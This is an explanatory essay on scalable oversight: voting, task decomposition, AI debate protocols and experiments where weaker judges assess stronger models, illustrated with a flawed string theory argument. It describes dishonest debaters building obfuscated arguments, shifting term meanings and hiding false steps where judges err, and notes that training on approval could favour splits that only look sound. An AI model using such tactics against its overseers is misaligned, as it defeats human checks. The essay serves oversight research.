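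Repeated judging is a cheap way to repair random error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a language model answers each step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. With two possible verdicts and independent votes, the wrong verdict wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

For p = 99% and a lead of two votes, the chance of getting a leaf wrong is about 1 in 9,800, which gives a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 leaves right. With a lead of three votes, the chance of error per leaf falls to about 1 in 970,000. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long arguments are not a problem in themselves.

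The calculation depends on three assumptions that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) states for this kind of voting: errors are independent, each voter is right more than half the time, and voters who are wrong don't all choose the same wrong answer. A step that misleads every chemist in the same way violates these assumptions. If nine chemists in ten find a false step convincing, a vote decided by a three-vote lead will endorse it with odds of 729 to 1, and asking more people makes the wrong verdict more likely. A hundred judges who looked up U(1)^496 in the same mistaken lecture notes would also agree on the wrong answer.

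Answers are also harder to combine when their errors share a cause. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. They imagine ten research papers that all seem to show an AI is safe but rest on the same unproven assumption. The KKLT construction raises the same difficulty. Suppose that judges correctly give each of its three stages a 60% chance of being under control. The chance that all three are under control depends on how the stages are related, which can't be determined from the three separate answers. It is 22% if the stages are independent, 60% if either all of them are under control or none are, and zero if a choice that makes one approximation safe always ruins another.

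### What gets lost in the split

These calculations all assume that the judges can understand their leaves and that the leaves together settle the question, but neither assumption holds for the whole of the anomaly argument.

To split the leaf that asks whether the gravitino contributes −495, someone would have to ask what kind of field the gravitino is, which of its components are physical, and what a certain formula gives at sixth order. Each of these questions introduces terms as unfamiliar to the chemist as "gravitino", so the smaller questions are no easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues say decomposition remains useful as long as people find each piece easier to judge correctly than the whole, and call it an open question how far this holds for the research they have in mind. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes sharing the work among specialists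 when no single expert can judge a task, using labels that only rule an answer out. But this requires specialists, so dividing the work among chemists wouldn't solve the problem.

An assumption that nobody mentions causes a different problem, because it has no leaf. For U(1)^496, a natural tree would contain three questions. Does the group have dimension 496? Does the total anomaly split into two factors? Does the added term cancel the gravitational anomaly? The correct answer to each is yes, and combining them in the obvious way leads to the conclusion that the theory is consistent, which is false. By the formal definition, this tree isn't a decomposition, since correct answers to its parts give a wrong answer to the whole. But a judge can't tell this from the definition without already knowing about the missing condition. Ought's design had some judges check whether the subclaims were enough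 to support the claim, but they missed gaps even in arguments about film reviews.

Someone therefore has to know enough to add the question that Adams and colleagues eventually asked, so choosing the split can take as much expertise as judging the result. AI agents that delegate to copies of themselves also have to learn this skill. According to *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), they must learn when to delegate, how to formulate the subtasks and how to combine the results. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) adds that they must judge whether a subtask is done, and reports that models not trained to do this write criteria that don't match the task. Leaving the split to the AI that wrote the string theory paper would be risky. If its reward depends on the judges' approval, training favours splits in which every leaf looks fine, whether or not the paper is sound.

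Some expert judgment doesn't come in steps. In 2005 Vafa doubted, correctly but without proof, that the theories with photon-like force carriers existed. A decomposition at the time would have had three verified steps in favour of U(1)^496, and it would probably have ignored Vafa's doubt because nobody could break it into parts. Experts' hunches are often wrong, so they shouldn't all be trusted, but a procedure that counts only explicit steps discards the good ones along with the bad.

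### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, pressed the problem of unfamiliar concepts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies throughout. He imagined copies of an agent that knows arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stops running at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A teacher can introduce second derivatives by comparing them to acceleration, but Yudkowsky thought no such comparison would let someone who doesn't understand calculus design anything with the technique.

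Yudkowsky allowed that the agents might still succeed by following rules they didn't understand, like the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing the language. But he argued that the agents' good intentions would then not influence the result, because none of them would know what the whole system was doing. A crowd of chemists might likewise reach the right verdict on the string theory paper by following instructions, but whether the verdict was correct would depend on the instructions and not on the chemists' judgment.

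Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties, and that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. But he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, and hoped to make them more capable without adding such pressures, so his case for good intentions didn't rest on every part understanding the whole. He believed the disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which to test this.

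That would have been the right way to settle the matter. In the comments, a defender of the proposal expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked about them and was told that work on easier problems, including some in physics, was making reasonable progress but much more slowly than hoped.

Yudkowsky's challenge was about inventing something, whereas the chemist only has to check it. That may not help much, since experts made a mistake about U(1)^496 while checking it.

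### Replies, and what they would require

One reply to the problem of unfamiliar concepts is to split the concepts too. A judge who doesn't know a word asks for a definition, then asks about the unfamiliar words in the definition, and so on. This works well for the dimension of SO(32), which can be found by counting pairs of axes. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a defender argued that people can divide among themselves any knowledge they can formalise. One person could keep track of one condition that a theory must satisfy, and another person the next.

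The definitions for the gravitino would have to end in words the chemist already knows. The chemist would also have to be able to use the concept, not just repeat its definition, and people learn to do that mostly by working through problems. Fully formal definitions would let the judges work without understanding the concept, but a computer could do that work, and someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what physicists mean.

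Judges could also have longer to study. One participant in that discussion thought that large teams of scientists working for a week each might reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that any number of scientists could do it in ten minutes each. In a week, someone can spend a day or two catching up on others' findings and still have time to add to them. This solution works only if catching up takes a small part of each judge's turn. The sixth-order identity might take the chemist an afternoon. The calculation behind −495 would probably take a year or more of graduate courses, and after enough such leaves the chemist would be an expert judge. Amplification also limits how long each person can work, because it learns from many examples of people's work. According to Yudkowsky, collecting enough of them would be impossible if each took a month.

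An AI tutor could shorten the study, but the chemist would then depend on it. The tutor would have to be reliable on the points where the paper might be wrong, and independent enough of the paper's author not to make the same mistakes. The chemist might also accept the tutor's mistakes. In another part of the experiment by Xu and colleagues, raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, and 77% adopted its suggestion when the model was right, but 61% did so when it was wrong. Developers could test a tutor on settled results by planting errors in a derivation and checking whether its students find them. This test wouldn't catch errors in the settled results themselves.

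To catch missing assumptions, the organisers could let the parts overlap, so that some judges see two or more steps together. When asked about sharing results between branches, the defender said that a judge who needs something from another branch can have that whole branch run again. This takes time, but amplification was never meant to write out the full tree.

Overlap is harder when nobody knows which steps belong together. A paper with 100 leaves has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The flaw in U(1)^496 involves at least three facts about the field B and the cancelling term. A judge who saw these facts together might have caught the error, but only if someone had written each one down as a leaf and the judge could see that they conflict.

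## How debate is meant to work and where it breaks

The flaw in U(1)^496 involved facts that a decomposition would probably have given to different judges. In a debate, an opponent who notices a conflict between facts can win by pointing it out, so nobody has to guess beforehand which facts need to be considered together.

### The game

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks a winner. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. Alice and Bob may give the same answer, so the rules never force either of them to defend a falsehood. Developers train the AIs on the verdicts, after which the system can answer questions without a debate.

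Suppose Alice says the forty-page string theory paper is correct and Bob says it isn't. A complete defence would cover all 1,000 lines and every possible objection to each. In the debate, Bob attacks one line, Alice answers, Bob attacks one point in her answer, and so on until they reach something the judge can settle. The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments. But if some other line had been weaker, a capable Bob would have attacked that one, so a win for Alice is evidence about the lines nobody discussed. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is some evidence about it, and a beginner can count the final score.

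This reasoning requires debaters to stand by what they have said. A debater who drops one point for another must lose, because otherwise the path would show little about the rest of the tree. In a small test, a program judged images of handwritten digits from six pixels that the debaters revealed. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its claim.

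Irving and colleagues also show how a debate can find one error in a very large calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, she is committed to 74 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob says that the upper half is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after ten halvings a single number is left, perhaps 961, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge has to check some addition along the way and then check that 961 is 31 × 31.

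The same method works on a 1,000-line derivation. Alice states what she has established by line 500, and Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten halvings are enough to find one false line, if Bob can tell each time which half contains it.

### What the complexity result says

To prove a result about the debate game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual definition of a manageable computation.

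Alone, H can settle only questions that it can compute for itself. If an AI gives it a proposed solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With an opponent it can do more, because Alice wins only if she has a statement that no reply from Bob can defeat. Each further turn adds a layer. The answer to a question q is yes if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes,

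where the even-numbered statements are Alice's and the odd-numbered ones are Bob's.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play in such debates settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting all the primes of up to 300 binary digits. Checking every candidate would take about 10⁹⁰ tests, but a debate halves the disputed range about 300 times and then tests the one number left.

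Optimal play is a very strong assumption. To point to the wrong half each time, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to find out. It also assumes that H applies its criteria without mistakes, so it can't show that a person would judge well enough. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and leave the question about people to experiments.

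In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that such theorems assume the judge already has a mathematical statement of the claim to be verified. He suggests that writing that statement may be "90% of the problem" when the claim is that an AI will be nice. A claim about the number of cubic curves is much easier to state precisely. The claim that the approximations in the KKLT construction are under control is somewhere in between.

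### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges. The debaters argued over physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

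| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states its claims in a fixed format, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Every round includes the question of which answer the claims really support |
| Used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate went on |
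| Raised the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs part of one's score |

The rule against misleading combinations would help with U(1)^496, because Bob could accept all three answers in the tree and argue that they don't support the conclusion.

The researchers could not stop dishonest debaters from often building obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a wrong conclusion in which neither debater can find the false step. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also help to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the debater has enough assumptions to defend almost anything, without knowing which of them are false.

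Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unpublished primes. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always say which could factor the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The false physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

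Halving the 1,000-line derivation no longer works if Bob can't tell which half contains the false line. If he picks a line at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance, someone would have to check 900 lines.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano examined two of them and found about 30 questions in less than half of the tree. The debaters' probabilities at the leaves were very close, and the largest gap was about 100% versus 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

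Barnes and Christiano think this happens because the reasons an expert has for a belief differ from any argument a layperson could check. The expert uses concepts that make the argument short and trusts them from experience. Without those concepts, the argument becomes so long that even the expert may be unable to find a mistake in it. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if searching at random would expose any flaw. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps fail.

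### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that an honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, even against a dishonest opponent who has it.

Alice gives the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob predicts how a person would judge each step and challenges one he expects a person to reject. The human judge then rules on that step. If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a long legal contract, a human rater would see only a small, fixed number of sentences.

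People don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so debate also has a version for uncertain judgments. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Alice reports a probability for each next entry in the record of the computation. Bob can stop the debate at any entry, and the judge then decides who is right about that entry. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins.

The competition between the two debaters is essential. Theorems show that a weak judge can check the work of a single powerful but untrusted AI, but only if the judge's criteria are stated mathematically. We can access human judgment only by asking people, and the theorems are false in that setting.

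Doubly-efficient debate suits the string theory paper quite well. Checking 1,000 lines is little work for an AI, and it would still be feasible if each line needed 1,000 smaller steps, so the argument's length is not the main obstacle. But the method requires the AIs to be able to write a complete argument that people could in principle verify by careful study. An AI that believes a result because it resembles thousands of other results may have no such argument.

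### Prover-estimator debate

For arguments too long to write out, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false step.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
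3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a leaf, which the human judge decides.

At the leaf, Alice receives a × (h − p), and Bob loses the same amount. p is Bob's probability, h is 1 if the judge accepts the leaf and 0 if not, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. If Bob gave 0.9 and Alice said this was too high, she gains 0.9 if the judge rejects the leaf and loses 0.1 if the judge accepts it. In earlier rounds, Bob's estimates for the subclaims replace the judge's verdict in the formula, so Alice can also profit when his estimates are inconsistent with each other.

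To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose for simplicity that Alice presents all 1,000 steps at once, and that one is false but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because the one false step could be any of the 1,000. If Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero. She can still earn a small reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the whole claim, so over many questions she does best by giving correct answers.

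Under the main theorem, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches a suitable equilibrium. This requires her to be able to answer every subclaim that could come up. Bob needs more computing power than she does, and one factor in the bound is 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten, so each split must have few parts. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so a particular verdict may still be wrong.

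The first version of the theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability, the other condition on Alice's argument. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and are now co-authors on the paper.

Stability is needed because an honest Alice can be in almost the same position as a dishonest one. Suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. Alice says that one estimate is too low and gains 0.001, this time without any risk. The two situations differ only in the rare large loss, and it would take about 1,000 debates to see one, which is no better than checking lines at random.

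Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the conclusion not to depend too much on any few subclaims. Suppose that someone changes the answers to the subclaims at random, in such a way that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

A small ρ means a robust argument. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on it support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs every one of q steps to hold, ρ is q.

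*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, handles the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. If Alice's claim is false and there are d levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate, and repeating the debate makes it close to certain that he will catch her. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

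The same paper also proves that if the only way to learn how people would judge is to ask them, finding a flawed subclaim takes at least on the order of ρᵈ queries. No set of rules can avoid this limit without using some further fact about how people judge. The limit applies to the total work of finding the flaw. A human judge may still need to rule on only one step, as in doubly-efficient debate, if the AIs can predict human judgments well enough to do the rest.

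### Whether a string theory derivation is stable

A typical derivation isn't stable. In the anomaly calculation, one wrong coefficient or one particle of the wrong handedness changes the result. With q essential parts at each of d levels, ρᵈ equals qᵈ, the number of leaves, so the protocols for stable arguments are no more efficient than checking the leaves at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as the likely example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest future protocols might require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for fuzzier ones.

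Independent confirmation can make a result more stable. Suppose three different methods give the number of cubic curves on the quintic, and the judge accepts any number that two of them support. The conclusion would fail only if at least two methods failed, so ρ is 1.5, compared with 3 if all three had to be right. But each method is still a long chain in which every step matters, so the improvement applies only to the top level of the tree. It helps most if the judge can compare the final numbers without going further down the tree.

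The KKLT construction is less suited to these protocols than a purely mathematical derivation. Its three stages must all be under control at once, and whether each one is under control is partly a matter of judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* recommends being very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and is highly sensitive to each of them. That seems reasonable for KKLT, given how long experts have disagreed about it.

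But an unstable argument can still be correct. Prover-estimator debate rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones, which makes it safe but less useful. If the verdict were used as a training reward, the system would get no credit for a correct derivation that depends on every line, as most derivations in string theory do. For the forty-page paper, writing out the whole argument and using doubly-efficient debate would be better.

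### The judge at the leaf

All these theorems for limited debaters model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no, and count its answer about each leaf as correct. If the judges are chemists who would say that the gravitino contributes +495, the theorems treat that as true whether or not it is. An ideal debate therefore finds the answer the chemists would reach if they ruled on every leaf, which is the true answer only if they judge the leaves well.

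In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined this assumption in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system was an AI doing research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person about 5 to 15 days. The sketch uses M for the process of exploring every argument and asking a human judge, or a model of one, about every leaf, which would be infeasible to run. It divides the case for correct answers into two claims, that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. The theorems about debate support only the first claim.

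M's answers will be true only if human judgments are good enough. UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones, which most judges would make in the same direction. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure these systematic errors. But UK AISI warns in its sketch that results from mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers, and that nobody knows how low the error rate would have to be. It calls good human input one of the most challenging parts of the case. The sketch gives no evidence that the relevant arguments would be stable.

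A judge's average accuracy can be misleading, because the debaters influence which leaves the judge sees. Suppose chemists judge 99% of leaves correctly and are systematically wrong about the rest. A sound paper of 1,000 lines then contains about ten lines that they would wrongly reject. If Bob chooses the line, he needs to find only one of them, and training rewards him for learning where they are. Alice could try to save the line by splitting it into steps that chemists judge correctly, but many lines may have no such steps. A dishonest Alice can exploit the same weakness by hiding a false step where chemists tend to approve it.

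In a debate about U(1)^496, Alice says that the theory is consistent and cites the three steps that people had verified. Bob raises Adams and colleagues' objection that the field B changes, so the cancelling term breaks the gauge symmetry. This improves on decomposition, because the chemist judging the debate now sees the missing condition. But Alice can reply that B doesn't change, or that some other term compensates. The chemist then has to choose between two confident statements, and asking for the calculation produces more statements of the same kind. A string theorist could probably have followed Bob's objection, since the published argument is short, but none of the theorems gives the chemist that ability.

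A judge can decide some leaves without understanding them. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are unique. If Alice denies that the free functor is unique, someone who doesn't know these terms can see that she is wrong. A chemist could check many steps of a string theory argument in the same way, by looking only at their logical form.

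This works only if every word keeps the same meaning. UK AISI warns that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each leaf is correct but the argument is invalid. This would be easy in the anomaly calculation, because physicists call both tr F⁶ and Tr F⁶ a trace, although they are different sums. A chemist who saw only the word "trace" at two separate leaves would not notice the change in meaning. Questioning a saved copy of the debater could expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include such questioning.

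UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the sketch, has proposed the related goal of assuming that people are usually right about familiar kinds of question, and designing protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far away from them. He compares this to knowing Newtonian physics but not the theories that replaced it. People who can't follow the newer theories may still see that a question involves speeds or energies at which nobody has tested the old one. A debate could then establish that the question is beyond them, even if the debate couldn't answer it.

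This might be quite useful to an expert judge. In the KKLT dispute, for example, a debate could identify the approximations that nobody has settled. But people don't always know where their judgment stops being reliable, as the experts' mistake about U(1)^496 shows. The chemist would at least know that questions about the gravitino are unfamiliar. A protocol that accurately reported that unfamiliarity would return "can't tell" for most of the steps the paper depends on.

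## What experiments with weaker judges have found

The theorems about debate assume that the judge rules correctly at each leaf. To test how well this assumption holds for real judges, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, let AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, and count how often the judge is right. The results depend heavily on what the judge lacks and on what the experimenters compare debate with.

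### Debates about evidence the judge lacks

The first experiments used questions about short stories. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The best-known positive result came in 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge could not see. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%.

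These judges' only disadvantage was that they had less information than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story. This suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, code and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

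Debate can also help people who already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds and could cite sources the experimenters supplied. For comparison, a single GPT-4o consultant with the same sources argued for a randomly chosen side.

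Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from about 63% to 56% after consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead could easily have been due to chance.

Consultancy did badly because judges were easy to persuade in either direction. When a judge was wrong and a consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When a judge was right and a consultant argued for the falsehood, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. Consultancy also made judges overconfident. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the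 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, though, because the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time, while every debate had someone arguing for the right one. In ordinary use, an AI mostly gives the answer it considers best. Open consultancy imitates this by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. This baseline is much harder to beat, because if the AI is usually right, a judge can score well just by believing it.

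### Laypeople and specialist questions

The New York University project had non-programmers judge code to test debate across an expertise gap. In each of its two pilots, five people judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges could use a search engine but visited fewer than one website per question on average.

The judges did well even with only a consultant, so the dishonest consultants were not fooling them. On easy questions, the models could not argue competently for a wrong answer. On harder ones, they made too many mistakes on both sides, and Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions suggested lying. The team therefore dropped the project in that form. The organisers did not count this as evidence against debate, because they never created the situation they wanted to study. More skilled dishonest consultants may still be able to fool the same judges.

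Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial had seemed more encouraging, since people with an unreliable assistant did better than both the assistant and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when people had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer.

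A person who answers the questions they know and copies an assistant on the rest can outscore both the assistant and their own unaided work, without anyone judging the assistant's answers. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each. A person who knows 40 answers and guesses the rest will get about 55 right. An assistant that is right 65% of the time on every kind of question will get about 65. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the assistant on the other 60, they will get about 40 + 39 = 79. But a chemist judging a string theory paper knows almost none of the answers, so following this strategy would mean accepting whatever the AI has written.

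The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because easy questions take fewer messages anyway. The pattern did not appear on the reading questions, where nobody could have known the answers beforehand.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

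The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted them all without doing any research would have done slightly better than either group.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence grew more when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as support. The list did little to prevent this. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

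This experiment comes closest to the chemist's position, and the same thing could plausibly happen with U(1)^496. The chemist might look up whether the group has the required dimension, find that it does, and trust the paper more, even though the error is elsewhere.

The main experiment did not include debate, but a preliminary one included a very short form of it. It used the same four fields and 192 people, who chatted with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

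A larger experiment with full debates had a more hopeful result, but on easier material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human decisions about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). For each question, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements for three rounds. Each participant saw only one debate.

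Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, assigned to either side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing. A group with an unluckily low first score tends to improve on the second attempt anyway, so the true effect of debate is probably smaller than 16 points. But accuracy also rose, from 52.0% to 63.0%, in another group whose members judged a debate before discussing it with each other, though that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

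More confident judges were also right more often. Across these two groups, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of verdicts from people who were at least 75% confident. When several judges' votes were weighted by their confidence, the combined verdict was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges talk to each other afterwards made no difference.

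The judges mostly lacked information. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Anyone can understand both statements, and a single fact decides between them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not require reasoning in several steps. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. The improvement is still real, but it is little evidence about how judges would do on the leaf question of whether the gravitino contributes −495.

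The contrast with model judges is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training and had little to gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. But the instructions told it both to hold the belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may show how it handles conflicting instructions more than how it weighs evidence.

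Carro and colleagues say their results resemble those of Google DeepMind's 2024 study, in which debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. They suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Their results with human judges don't fit this idea well, since the gap was presumably largest for people, who still benefited from debate.

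### When the judge can check the critic

Elasky and colleagues removed two of the features that had favoured debate. No information was hidden from the judge, and no model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

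The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself rather than just summarising what it had read.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
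|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

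In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. These judges also checked less after hearing from a critic. They reported its disagreement and weighed it against the proposer's word, although they could have tested it.

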